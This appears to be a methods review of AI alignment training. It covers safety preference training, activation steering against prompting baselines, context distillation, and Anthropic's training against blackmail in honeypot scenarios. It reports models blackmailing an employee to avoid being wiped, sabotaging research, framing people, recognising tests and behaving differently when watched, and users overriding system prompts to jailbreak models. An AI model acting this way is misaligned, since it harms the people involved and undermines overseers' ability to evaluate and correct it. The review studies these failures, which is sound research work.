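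Llama-3.1-8B had an attack success rate of 56 percent after training on GPT-4o's responses and 16 percent after training on its own. The averages over the six models were 54 and 14 percent. During training on GPT-4o's responses, the loss dropped almost to zero within a few steps, and a simple classifier could separate preferred from rejected responses almost perfectly. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models learned superficial differences between the two writers instead of what made a response safe. In a similar condition with human-chosen responses, matching the responses' average length, cleaning up their format or matching their relevance didn't solve the problem, so it's still unclear what the superficial differences are.

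But the two conditions also differed in how the team chose the preferred response. In the GPT-4o condition, they always preferred GPT-4o's response, while in the self-written condition a reward model chose. A third condition used the reward model to choose from a pool of responses by 11 models, including GPT-4o and the model itself. The average attack success rate there was 22 percent, much closer to the 14 percent with self-written responses than to the 54 percent with GPT-4o. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from automatically preferring the stronger model's response, and much less from including other models' responses in the data.

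Even the remaining gap depends on how attacks are scored. Wang and colleagues also counted an attack as successful whenever the answer lacked stock refusal phrases. By that count, attacks succeeded 36 percent of the time after training on the 11-model pool, 54 percent with self-written responses and 77 percent with pairs that included GPT-4o's responses. This method counts unusually worded refusals as successful attacks, so GPT-4o's judgements are probably the better guide to harm.

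These results don't contradict Sharma and colleagues' finding that a stronger model's responses make good examples to imitate, because Wang and colleagues used such responses as the winning side of a preference pair. But the safety results suggest that building pairs with one response from the teacher, as Sharma and colleagues did, could be a poor test of AI feedback when the teacher is much stronger than the student.

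Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, compared DPO, PPO, KTO and ORPO. They trained the same SFT version of LLaMA-7B with each algorithm, using the same mixture of general and safety preferences. KTO learns from single responses labelled good or bad, and ORPO combines SFT on the preferred response with a preference term. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered instead of refusing, when responses were sampled with little randomness.

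| Model | PKU-SafeRLHF (source of the safety training data) | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT starting point | 17.4 | 57.9 | 91.4 |
| DPO | 1.9 | 12.6 | 2.6 |
| PPO | 6.1 | 18.0 | 0.4 |
| KTO | 4.5 | 31.2 | 37.1 |
| ORPO | 7.4 | 39.0 | 50.1 |

None of the five models refused more than 2.2 percent of ordinary requests under the same setting, so the gains did not come from refusing everything. DPO and PPO generalised best to the two unfamiliar data sets, though neither was best on both.

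The first row is not a fair baseline because the SFT model had never seen the safety data, so the fall from 91.4 to 2.6 percent on DataAdvisor combines the effects of the safety data and DPO. To isolate DPO's share, Janiak and colleagues would have needed to fine-tune the SFT model on the preferred safety responses as well, a comparison that Sharma and colleagues did run for instruction-following. Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up is non-standard, and they point out that ORPO's safety results did not seem to benefit from its SFT term. This suggests that SFT contributed little, but ORPO's other term and its different training settings could also explain its result.

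Two small projects from 2026 combined safety SFT with DPO or tried DPO before it. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) found that in Hausa, SFT improved how fluently a model refused and DPO improved its choice of when to refuse. SFT on the hand-checked data alone made the model refuse 40.5 percent of harmless prompts. After DPO, 94 to 95 percent of its refusals were in poor Hausa. A single safety score could favour either method, depending on whether it rewarded precision or fluency.

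*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports three failed attempts to make a one-billion-parameter Portuguese model safer with DPO before any safety SFT. In one, the training metrics were nearly perfect, but the model refused none of 16 harmful test requests. DPO had taught it to rank the two responses in each training pair correctly without making refusals likely enough to appear in its output.

### Rankings at different model sizes

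*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026), the largest controlled comparison of many algorithms covered here, measures maths instead of safety. Its roughly 240 experiments shared code, data and optimiser settings. At 1.5 billion parameters, no DPO variant significantly beat plain DPO on school maths problems after correction for multiple comparisons. With five seeds each, the test could have missed moderate gains, and even the best variant's 4.1-point lead over DPO was not significant. All the methods also used the same learning rate, which may have handicapped some of them.

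The ranking reversed at the larger model size. At 1.5 billion parameters, SFT scored 54.4 percent, DPO 49.1 and a DPO variant called SimPO 38.7. At 7 billion, SimPO scored 85.8, DPO 83.9 and SFT 76.4. But the scoring required a particular answer format, which SimPO's answers followed unusually well at that size and SFT's often did not. A more lenient rule for extracting answers shrinks the 9.4-point gap between them to about 0.6.

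## Prompting as a baseline for steering methods

Before training a model to behave differently, a developer can ask it to. If a short instruction produces the same change as a new method, the method's improvement over the uninstructed model is not a reason to adopt it. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares prompting with steering methods, which alter a model's internal activations while it runs.

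### Steering with a vector

After each layer of a language model, a list of numbers called activations, h, represents the current token and its context. In the simplest form of steering, the developer picks a layer and adds a fixed vector w at every token:

h ← h + αw

The number α sets the strength. Later layers compute from the altered activations, so the output shifts towards whatever w represents. The difference-in-means method finds w from example texts:

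w = average h over texts with the target concept − average h over texts without it

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) supplies candidate vectors without labelled examples. It is a small network that turns h into a much longer list of features, z, and then rebuilds h from them:

z = σ(h·W_enc + b_enc)  and  ĥ = z·W_dec + b_dec

The function σ sets weak features to zero, and training penalises active features, so only a few are active for any token. Each feature's row in W_dec is the direction it contributes to the activations, and a developer can use that row as w. A language model labels each feature based on the texts that activate it. In principle, a developer could find an unwanted behaviour among the labels and steer away from it.

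### How AxBench scores and ranks the methods

Wu and colleagues tested two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, open Google models with about 2 and 9 billion parameters. For each layer, they took 500 concepts from the labels of SAE features. The steered model answered ordinary instructions, and GPT-4o-mini rated each response 0, 1 or 2 on three criteria: whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

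score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency), or 0 if any rating is 0

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. A good answer that omits the concept scores 0, and so does one that repeats the concept and ignores the question. These are the average scores over each model's two layers:

| Method | What it changes | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The input | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | Activations, through a small trained edit | 0.71 | 0.77 |
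| Full SFT (20 concepts only) | All weights | 0.68 | not tested |
| LoRA | A small trained addition to the weights | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 (introduced with AxBench) | Activations, along one trained direction | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference in means | Activations, along one computed direction | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| SAE | Activations, along one feature's direction | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Across all four layers, prompting averaged 0.894 and SAEs averaged 0.165. Because the lowest possible score above zero is 1, at least 83 percent of the SAE-steered responses must have scored zero, which means they failed completely on some criterion. The benchmark counts LoReFT as fine-tuning. Prompting's lead over LoReFT comes almost entirely from the larger model, which was much better at following the prompt.

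### What makes a prompt baseline fair

A prompt baseline should get as much effort as the method it competes with. In AxBench, GPT-4o-mini wrote a separate prompt for each concept, sometimes with examples, so the baseline was stronger than a one-line request. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the training examples for the supervised methods. For each concept, AxBench tried 14 steering strengths on five instructions and scored the best one on five other instructions, but it tried only one prompt. Prompting's lead is more convincing because this extra tuning favoured steering.

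The prompt and the steering method also need the same information about the target behaviour. The prompt contained the concept's description, and the supervised methods learned from 144 examples based on that description. The SAE depended on its feature having the right label. If the label is wrong, the prompt still describes the concept being judged, but the SAE steers towards something else. Using the labelled examples to choose SAE features greatly improved the detection of concepts in text, but the steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.157.

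*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) relabelled SAE features by matching them to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts. The relabelled features scored close to AxBench's result for LoRA, though still below prompting. Poor labels therefore seem to explain part of the SAEs' low score. However, the LoRA score came from the original concepts, and LoRA might have scored higher on the new, simpler ones, as prompting did. The procedure also keeps only the features that best match a tag, so a developer who needs a particular behaviour may not find a feature for it.

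The steering method and the prompting baseline also have to be tested on the same questions in the same format. Apart from the prompt being tested, any instructions, such as a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), have to be the same too.

Jørgensen and Hansen point out that the prompt baseline can seem unfair, because developers trained these models to follow instructions. Whether this matters depends on the claim. A developer choosing how to control a model already has one that follows instructions, so the prompt is the right baseline. A researcher who wants to know whether an SAE feature represents baseball can learn that by steering with it, even if a prompt makes the model write about baseball more.

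### Better-trained steering

The original ranking also understated what some steering methods could do. In AxBench, the worst method was a vector trained to make the example responses more likely, which scored 0.024 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a vector with the same kind of objective that scored 0.788 at that layer. They varied the steering strength during training, added a bias term and searched over settings with 72 runs. Their new preference-based objective, RePS, raised the score to 0.892. Someone who compared only 0.024 with 0.892 could credit the new objective with a gain that came mostly from the other changes.

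Prompting still led at that layer with 1.075, and on Gemma-3-27B it scored 1.547 against 1.269 for the RePS vector. On Gemma-2-2B, some of the newly trained methods scored higher than prompting. But the prompt scores there came from AxBench, so only the steering methods had benefited from a large search for better settings.

One reason a fixed vector does worse may be that it pushes equally hard at every token. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured how a prompt changes the activations and found large changes at some tokens and almost none at others. They therefore let the strength depend on the activations:

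h ← h + α · max(0, h·u + b) · w

They trained u, b and w to reproduce the effect of a prompt, using only cases where the prompt had worked. They reported results that compared favourably with prompting on AxBench.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 methods, including this one, for a broader set of side effects. The earlier benchmark penalised only irrelevant or clumsy answers, while this study also measured knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks. On both Gemma-2 models, no activation-steering method expressed the concept more strongly than the prompt baseline without causing more side effects overall. The study applied all single-layer methods at layer 20, which may not suit all of them.

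In most of these tests, the model only has to mention a topic, which is quite different from being honest or harmless. The ranking of steering and prompting can also change with the behaviour. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that, on Llama 3.1 8B, steering scored slightly higher than prompting for personality traits (90.8 to 87.9) but much lower for imitating public figures (51.4 to 89.1). Its explanation is that steering can strengthen a disposition the model already has but is less able to supply knowledge.

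### Training a prompt's effect into the model

Researchers used prompts as an alignment baseline well before these benchmarks. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) gave pretrained models a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 fictional conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. Two of the researchers wrote it without tuning it to any test. The prompt improved scores on their tests of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and reduced toxic text, although none of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a harmful request. The largest models lost little or no ability on other tasks.

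The content of the prompt mattered a great deal. People seemed to like the models less when the prompt contained only one conversation. Examples from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, improved scores on that test much more than the general prompt did. A weak prompt baseline can therefore make training seem necessary for a problem that a better prompt would do much to solve.

But a prompt of 4,600 words takes up around 6,000 tokens, most of the 8,192 that these models could read at once. To free that space, Askell and colleagues introduced context distillation, which trains a model without the prompt to behave like the same model with it. The training loss is

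L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

Here C is the prompt, X is ordinary text, p₀ is the original model and p_θ is the model in training. D_KL, the KL divergence, measures how far p_θ's predictions are from p₀'s. At each token of X, the original model predicts the next token from C and the text so far. The model in training is given only the text so far and learns to make the same prediction.

Context distillation differs from fine-tuning on the prompt itself because it preserves the effect of having the prompt in context. If the prompt C is the list of numbers from 1 to 63, a model that has just read C predicts 64 next. A model fine-tuned on C learns that such lists are common, but learns nothing that would make it start with 64.

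The distilled models matched the prompted ones on many tests, including toxicity. In direct comparisons, people preferred the prompted model about 53 percent of the time, which is weak evidence that distillation lost some of the prompt's effect. Developers still use versions of the technique. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) generated answers with a written set of rules in the prompt, kept those that followed the rules, and trained on them with the rules removed from the prompt.

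### A constitution in the prompt or in training

Context distillation keeps the instructions the same and only moves them from the prompt into the model's weights. Most comparisons between prompting and training change more than that. *Constitutional Adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026), for example, compared two ways of using the constitution in which Anthropic sets out how its Claude models should behave. In one condition, a summary of it went in the system prompt. In the other, Claude Opus 5 used the document to write about 18,000 advice conversations and stories (45 million tokens), and the team trained small add-ons to a model on them. Some add-ons were LoRA adapters, and others steered activations with a strength that varied by token.

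The team also used the same procedure to produce a control set from a handbook that covers careful work but has no ethical content, and trained add-ons on it. Subtracting the control add-on from the constitutional one removes effects common to both, such as writing style. The main experiments used the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 with three seeds.

The system prompts worked about as well as the add-ons against short, single-message jailbreaks. The prompts did worse once the team inserted long passages from books between the system prompt and the attack, and eventually the model defended itself less well than it did with no system prompt. In attacks spread over several messages, the constitutional add-ons raised the defence rate by about 15 points over the undefended model, and the subtracted versions raised it by about 30. Both gains were much larger than those from the prompts. In one set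 of misalignment tests, the prompts had no significant effect, while the add-ons produced large improvements.

The add-ons trained on the control set made the model easier to jailbreak, so training on any well-written text from a strong model was not enough. But the comparison with the prompt is still unequal, because the add-ons had more information. The prompt contained a summary of an 84-page document, whereas the add-ons were trained on 45 million tokens in which a much stronger model had worked out how to apply the document. Distilling the same summary into an add-on would separate the benefit of training from the benefit of extra material.

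The position of the prompt may matter too. In Wu and colleagues' follow-up to AxBench, an attacker filled the conversation with examples of the model breaking its instructions. A system prompt placed before the user's message did much worse than steering, but a system prompt placed after the message did about as well as steering. A developer might therefore recover some of the lost protection by repeating the instructions near the end of a long conversation.

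At the default strength, the subtracted versions also increased refusals of harmless requests by 10 to 18 points, somewhat more than prompting did, and the add-ons reduced performance at coding and using tools.

### When matching a prompt is enough

A method that only ties with a prompt can still be worth using if it takes less compute to run. Training takes about three times as much compute per token as inference, so one training pass over 45 million tokens takes about as much compute as processing a 1,000-token prompt 135,000 times. A busy service could reach that many conversations quickly. This comparison leaves out the work of writing the training documents and tuning the training, and a developer can save compute on the prompt by storing the processed version for reuse. Even a stored prompt takes up space in the context window that the conversation could use.

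Robustness to users is a stronger reason. A system prompt and a user's message are both text, so a user can tell the model to ignore the system prompt. Wu and colleagues tested this by trying to keep Gemma-3 models from producing particular content. Higher scores mean better suppression, and relevance and fluency count as before. The attack rows show results for the better of two prompt positions.

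| Test | Model size | Prompt | RePS vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 12 billion | 1.297 | 1.035 |
| No attack | 27 billion | 1.258 | 1.031 |
| User countermands the system prompt | 12 billion | 0.427 | 0.870 |
| User countermands the system prompt | 27 billion | 0.275 | 0.734 |

The two tests used different concepts, so the scores with and without an attack are not directly comparable. Within each test, though, one method was clearly better. The prompt beat the vector when users weren't trying to override it, and lost to it when they were. The prompt was also weaker under attack on the larger model, perhaps because a model that follows instructions well also follows the attacker's.

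## Which steps mattered in Anthropic's ethical-advice training

A developer can also use a prompt to write better training examples, then delete the prompt before training on them. Anthropic did this to stop its Claude models from using blackmail in test scenarios. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on examples of Claude giving users ethical advice almost eliminated the behaviour, although the examples looked nothing like the test. Writing the examples took six steps, and the team removed two of them, one at a time, to see how much the result depended on each.

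### The test scenarios

The test comes from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of models working as agents, meaning they carry out tasks on their own using tools such as email. Each scenario is a honeypot, a fictional situation that gives the model a goal and an unethical way to pursue it. In one, the model reads a company's emails and learns that an employee is about to wipe the model and is having an affair. The model can accept being wiped or threaten to reveal the affair. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail up to 96 percent of the time.

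Kutasov and colleagues compared data sets by fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on each and measuring its average rate of misaligned actions across three tests. The tests gave the model opportunities to commit blackmail, sabotage research, and frame someone for a crime. Before fine-tuning, the average rate was 22 percent. The model's pretraining ended before Anthropic published the scenarios, so its pretraining data could not have included them.

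### From 22 percent to about 1 percent

The team began by training on scenarios like the test. Claude generated tens of thousands of honeypots, the team sampled responses to them, and a language model filtered out the responses that misbehaved. SFT on about 10,000 of the remaining transcripts reduced misalignment only from 22 to 15 percent, even though every transcript showed the right behaviour in a very similar situation. Filtering with the reward model from Claude's RLHF training was even less effective.

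Next, the team added a paragraph to the system prompt while sampling the responses and removed it before training. This resembles context distillation, but the model learns from sampled responses rather than full predictions. The most successful paragraph described an assistant that admits uncertainty, opposes deception and leaves final decisions to humans. The team again kept only responses that showed good behaviour, but the model now discussed its ethical obligations in them more often. Training on these responses reduced misalignment to about 3 percent.

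In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. In one transcript, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network the automated defences should be able to affect without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold, explains why the decision belongs to people who know the grid, and suggests ways to speed up approval.

| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
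|---|---|---|
| None (Claude Sonnet 4) | 0 | 22% |
| Honeypots, filtered for good behaviour | about 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots, with an added system prompt during sampling | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

Claude Sonnet 4 also wrote the advice data, so a stronger teacher can't explain that gain. The 3 percent figure slightly overstates the improvement because it comes from the best of several added paragraphs, but a fall from 15 to 3 percent is unlikely to be luck.

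### Matching the number of transcripts

Filtering can leave data sets of different sizes. If the added paragraph made Claude behave well more often, more transcripts would have passed the filter, and those extra examples could have caused the better result. To check this, Kutasov and colleagues cut every data set to 8,000 transcripts and repeated some of the measurements. The results were similar, so the number of examples does not explain the advantage of the added system prompt.

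Conditions matched by transcript count can still differ in transcript length. Responses that discuss ethics may be longer, which would give that condition more tokens and more training compute. But they would have to be much longer to explain the drop in misalignment from 15 to 3 percent. With the added system prompt, nearly tripling the data cut misalignment from about 3 to about 1 percent. On that rough trend, a drop from 15 to 3 percent would take around five times as much text.

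The advice data probably weren't part of this check. The one transcript that Kutasov and colleagues chose at random to publish is roughly 1,100 tokens long. If that is typical, 3 million tokens contain fewer than 3,000 transcripts. But the advice condition needs the check less, because it had the least data and training, and neither would normally be an advantage.

### Removing one step at a time

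The team made the advice data in six steps:

1. Divide Claude's constitution into sections.
2. Generate scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem with fairly high stakes.
3. Have Claude draft the prompt for each scenario.
4. Have Claude review the prompt and improve it.
5. Generate a response with an added system prompt that encourages Claude to follow the constitution.
6. Show Claude the whole transcript and the relevant section of the constitution, and have it rewrite the response to fit the constitution better.

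The team then ran two ablations, each omitting one step. Without step 4, misalignment was 2 percent, within the error bars of the full pipeline's result. Without step 6, it was 19 percent. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that rewriting the response "accounts for a 19x reduction in misalignment rate".

This is the effect of rewriting when the other five steps are already in place, not its share of the total improvement. The whole pipeline reduced misalignment 22-fold, from 22 to 1 percent. To divide the credit, and to tell whether the other steps contributed almost nothing, the team would also need to know what rewriting does without them. The missing condition would apply only the rewriting step to responses to ordinary user questions. The table shows two invented results for it. The last two columns show each part's contribution, averaged over adding rewriting last and adding it first.

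| Misalignment with rewriting only (invented) | Further reduction from steps 1 to 5 | Credit to rewriting | Credit to steps 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 19.5 points | 1.5 points |
| 15% | 15-fold | 12.5 points | 8.5 points |

In the second row, a leave-one-out ablation would credit steps 1 to 5 with a 15-fold reduction and rewriting with a 19-fold one. Their product is 285-fold, far more than the actual 22-fold reduction, because the ablation credits each part with an improvement that needs both.

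The ratio is also sensitive to small errors because the final rate is so low. If the full pipeline's true rate were 2 percent, rewriting would have produced a 9.5-fold reduction instead of 19-fold. The reduction in percentage points would only change from 18 to 17.

The weak result for step 4 needs similar care. Rewriting the response may compensate for a poor prompt. If so, improving the prompts would matter more in a pipeline without step 6.

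### Advice or rewriting?

The ablation also complicates the comparison between advice and honeypots. Before the rewriting step, Claude had produced the advice responses in much the same way as the better honeypot responses, using an added system prompt for both.

| Training data | Added system prompt | Added system prompt, then rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (30 million tokens) | about 3% | Not reported |
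| Advice (3 million tokens) | 19% | about 1% |

In the left column, the honeypots did far better, but they had ten times as many tokens and a different added prompt, so this doesn't prove that honeypots are better material. The result does show that advice scenarios alone were not enough to produce the low rate. To find out whether the advice format adds anything on this test, the team would need to rewrite the honeypot responses with the constitution in view, then train on 3 million tokens of them.

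*Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account of the same work, attributes the 3 percent result to rewritten responses. The full post attributes it to an added system prompt. That description is probably accurate, because the post includes the wording of each prompt.

### Do the reasons matter?

Kutasov and colleagues think the best data worked because the responses explain why an action is right. Rewriting adds such explanations, but it also gives Claude a second attempt, brings in text from the constitution and may change the length and style. In a control, Claude could rewrite the responses just as thoroughly without adding ethical reasons.

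de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tried controls of this kind on much smaller models. In one experiment, they trained a 4-billion-parameter model on maths solutions that put the final answer in a box, then tested whether it boxed answers to other kinds of question.

| Sentence at the start of each training response | Boxed answers outside maths |
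|---|---|
| None | 10.3% |
| "This is one question from a larger set of problems." | 62.5% |
| A statement that the model always boxes its final answer | 94.5% |

A sentence that never mentions boxes produced 52 of the 84 points between the first and last rows, so comparing only those two rows would give the stated rule too much credit. Other neutral sentences produced between 11 and 34 points. De la Fuente and Conmy can't explain this, though they suggest that the sentence in the table may encourage the model to treat every prompt as a problem with a formatted answer. No neutral sentence came close to 94.5 percent, so the stated rule also had an effect of its own.

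Another experiment was closer to Anthropic's. GPT-4.1 wrote answers to everyday questions involving animals, such as whether to kill a harmless spider, and rewrote them to make the moral reasons more explicit. It then made a control version with the same recommendations but only practical reasons, such as avoiding a mess. Models trained on the moral reasons expressed more concern for animals when answering new questions. Since the prompts and recommendations matched, this is better evidence that the content of the reasons matters. But the score measured how much concern a model expressed, and a model could learn to express concern from the wording without acting differently.

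The choice of rewriting model also mattered. The small model picked up the target behaviour more strongly from answers rewritten by GPT-4.1 than from answers it had rewritten itself, but it lost more accuracy on difficult science questions. In the animal experiment and a similar one on self-preservation, the small model scored about 73 percent on those questions before training, 67 to 69 percent after training on its own rewrites, and 57 to 60 percent after training on rewrites by GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5. Rewrites by a larger model from the small model's own family reduced accuracy about as little as its own rewrites did. Anthropic may have avoided most of this loss, because Claude Sonnet 4 was trained on text it had written.

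### The compute spent on writing the data

Kutasov and colleagues describe the advice data as 28 times more efficient, which is the ratio of 85 million to 3 million training tokens. That ratio excludes the compute used to write the data, and the advice pipeline used more model calls per transcript.

Writing the data could use roughly six times as much compute as training on them, assuming that the model that writes the data is the same size as the one in training and that each call reads 3,000 tokens and writes 1,000. Steps 2 to 6 take five calls, or 20,000 tokens, for each advice transcript. At two FLOPs per parameter per token, those calls use 40,000 FLOPs per parameter. Training once on the finished transcript of 1,100 tokens uses 6,600 FLOPs per parameter, at six per token.

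A honeypot transcript needs at least three model calls, to write the scenario, respond and judge the response. Under the same assumptions, these calls take 24,000 FLOPs per parameter, and training on the transcript's roughly 3,000 tokens takes another 18,000. The full honeypot data set would then need about 9 times as much compute as the advice data, rather than 28 times. The size of the advice data's advantage therefore depends heavily on which compute the developer counts.

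Even this leaves out the data sets the team tried and abandoned. Kutasov and colleagues call iterating through many variants one of the most important parts of the work. But a developer can reuse finished data to train several models.

### Results on separate audits

On the honeypot tests, training on the large honeypot data set worked about as well as training on the advice data. To see whether either improved behaviour more generally, the team ran an older version of Anthropic's automated audit, which covers a much broader set of failures. Training on either 30 or 85 million tokens of honeypot data did not reduce misalignment on this audit. The model trained on advice scored best overall on misaligned behaviour.

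This is the study's best evidence for choosing advice over honeypots. All the models in the comparison started from Claude Sonnet 4, and the honeypot models had more training data, so neither a better base model nor more data can explain the result. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the advice format, because the advice data also differed in its rewriting step and its use of the constitution.

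Kutasov and colleagues see the same pattern in Anthropic's released models. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, but not Claude Opus 4.5, on honeypots. Sonnet 4.5 almost never chose blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Opus 4.5. An outside test suite, *AM-Bench* (2026), found misaligned behaviour in about 7 percent of Sonnet 4.5's responses and 0.2 percent of Sonnet 4.6's. These comparisons are much weaker evidence, because the models differ in many other ways. The same kind of evidence could also support honeypot training, since Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports large improvements over earlier models on audit measures of harmful actions.

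### Models that recognise the test

A model can also score well on a honeypot because it recognises the situation as a test. Training on thousands of similar scenarios could make this more likely. During training, Sonnet 4.5 said more and more often that it was being tested, and its internal representations of test situations grew stronger. Suppressing those representations moderately increased misaligned behaviour.

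For Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed the honeypot-like prompts from training and used requests for help with ethical problems instead. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), an early version of the model was less likely than Sonnet 4.5 to mention being tested, but the rate rose to a similar level during training. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to think about the motives behind a prompt was partly responsible. Advice data could therefore have the same side effect as honeypots.

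Anthropic then used steering vectors to suppress Opus 4.5's representations of being tested. Blackmail increased slightly with some of the vectors, while sabotage and framing did not change. This suggests that recognising the test explains little of Opus 4.5's good score, although the vectors may not suppress every form of recognition.

The doubt is greater for Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic now says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. But it declined to give full results for a related set of tests in Haiku 4.5's system card, according to a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. The model had often said that it was being tested, so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent its behaviour in real situations.

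Once every model scores close to zero, the test can't show which method is better. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) tested a prompting method on two of the published scenarios, but four current models took no harmful action in 48 runs, with or without the method, so there was no harmful behavior for it to reduce.

### Training on documents about the constitution

Kutasov and colleagues also tested alignment midtraining, a stage before fine-tuning that continues pretraining on documents about how a model should behave. Claude wrote blog posts, podcast transcripts and other documents about its constitution, along with stories about AI systems that behave well. With a large set of these documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. This result isn't comparable with the fall from 22 to 1 percent, because it covers blackmail alone and the models started from a base model and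 had only generic fine-tuning after midtraining.

The baseline skipped the document stage, so it also had less training. A control trained on the same number of tokens of unrelated text would separate the effect of the documents' content from the effect of extra training. The team did control for content when comparing formats, by turning each document into a question and answer and training separate models on the two versions. The documents worked better for teaching facts about the constitution and had a smaller advantage on open-ended questions about values.

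The blackmail rate kept falling as the team increased the documents to about 350 million tokens. However, the smaller data sets were not random subsets of the larger ones and had a slightly different mix of documents, so the trend combines the effects of quantity and content. Kutasov and colleagues point this out and expect the effect of the different mix to be too small to notice.

They may be right, but their other results show that content can matter a lot. In a separate experiment, adding about 30 million tokens of stories to the documents cut blackmail and other misaligned behaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The largest set of documents cut blackmail from over 60 percent to 25 percent, a factor of about 2.4. If the larger sets had a better mix of content, part of the apparent benefit of scale could come from the mix. Drawing every smaller set at random from the largest one would remove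 this problem.

### Reinforcement learning from four starting points

Later training can undo an improvement, so the team ran reinforcement learning on four versions of a smaller Claude model:

| Version | Documents about the constitution | Fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| A | No | Generic chats and agent tasks |
| B | Yes | The same generic data |
| C | Yes | High-quality examples of harmless behaviour |
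| D | Yes | Answers about the model's values and beliefs |

The versions that were better aligned at the start kept their lead throughout. Comparing A with B gives the effect of the document stage, including its extra tokens. Comparing B with C or D gives the effect of changing the fine-tuning data in a model already trained on the documents. No version used the better fine-tuning data without the documents, so these four runs can't show whether that data would have worked equally well on its own.

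The team used only reinforcement-learning tasks that target harmlessness, because these seemed most likely to reduce misalignment. This gave the baseline a good chance to catch up, which makes the lasting lead more impressive. But it leaves open whether the lead would persist through long training on tasks such as coding, which reward results.

Kutasov and colleagues also say that the document training "interacts positively" with reinforcement learning. To establish this, they would have to show that reinforcement learning helped more after document training than without it. A lasting lead isn't enough, because the document-trained version would keep its lead without any interaction if reinforcement learning lowered misalignment by 10 points from every starting point.

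In a last experiment, the team kept the users' requests the same but added more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools the model never needed to the reinforcement-learning tasks. Misalignment on the honeypot tests then fell slightly but significantly faster. Because the requests stayed the same, the gain can't have come from easier or more relevant ones. But the team changed the tools and the system prompts together, so either could have produced it.

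## Token-matched tests of training on alignment documents

When Anthropic tested training on documents about Claude's constitution, its baseline model skipped the document stage, so extra training could explain part of the improvement. A better-controlled design trains every model on the same amount of text at that stage and varies only the subject of the text. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) used this design in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, then changed the later training to see how easily the benefit disappears.

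### Three stages and a matched control

The main experiments used three base models: Gemma 3 with 12 and 27 billion parameters, and GLM-4.5-Air with about 110 billion. Each model went through three stages:

1. In alignment midtraining, the base model reads synthetic documents about a rule or motivation, mixed with an equal number of tokens of ordinary pretraining text.
2. In instruction fine-tuning, about 100 million tokens of general conversations turn it into an assistant.
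3. In elicitation fine-tuning, SFT on 8,192 examples teaches it the task that the team will use as a test.

In the largest comparison with a full set of controls, the midtrained model was trained on 190 million tokens of alignment documents (four passes over 47.5 million) and 190 million tokens of ordinary text, while the control model was trained on 380 million tokens of ordinary text.

Even when token counts match, the documents also familiarise a model with the setting and vocabulary of the test. To control for this, the team wrote a second set of documents about the same setting that promotes the opposite motivation. A planning model chose the titles and audiences without being given either motivation, and the same writing model produced both versions of each document.

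### Choosing crews by charter or by cost

The test takes place in an invented world where an AI clerk assigns trading runs to crews. Under one motivation, the clerk follows a charter. A crew qualifies if it has enough skill, has made fewer than three runs that week and holds any required specialty. Four tie-breaking rules then choose among the qualified crews, starting with a preference for the crew with the fewest runs that year. Under the other motivation, the clerk maximises profit by picking the cheapest crew. The charter never mentions cost, so the team could change prices to make the two motivations lead to the same choice or different ones.

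In one training example, a run of difficulty 4 needs three sailors for five days. A crew called Kest has a skill of 5, and the other four crews have 2 or 3. Kest quotes 405 coins and the next cheapest crew quotes 510, so a clerk would choose Kest whether following the charter or maximising profit. The example is ambiguous because the correct choice doesn't show which motivation led to it. If Kest charged 30 coins per sailor per day instead of 20, its quote would be 555, and only a clerk following the charter would choose it.

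Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models on ambiguous examples and tested them on cases where the motivations conflict. They then repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the 8,192 examples (2 percent) replaced by ones that clearly favour one side. The table shows how often GLM-4.5-Air chose the charter's crew.

| Midtraining documents | All examples ambiguous | 2% favour profit | 2% favour the charter |
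|---|---|---|---|
| About the charter | 90% | 13% | 92% |
| Unrelated (control) | 37% | 5% | 77% |
| About profit | 5% | 0% | 38% |

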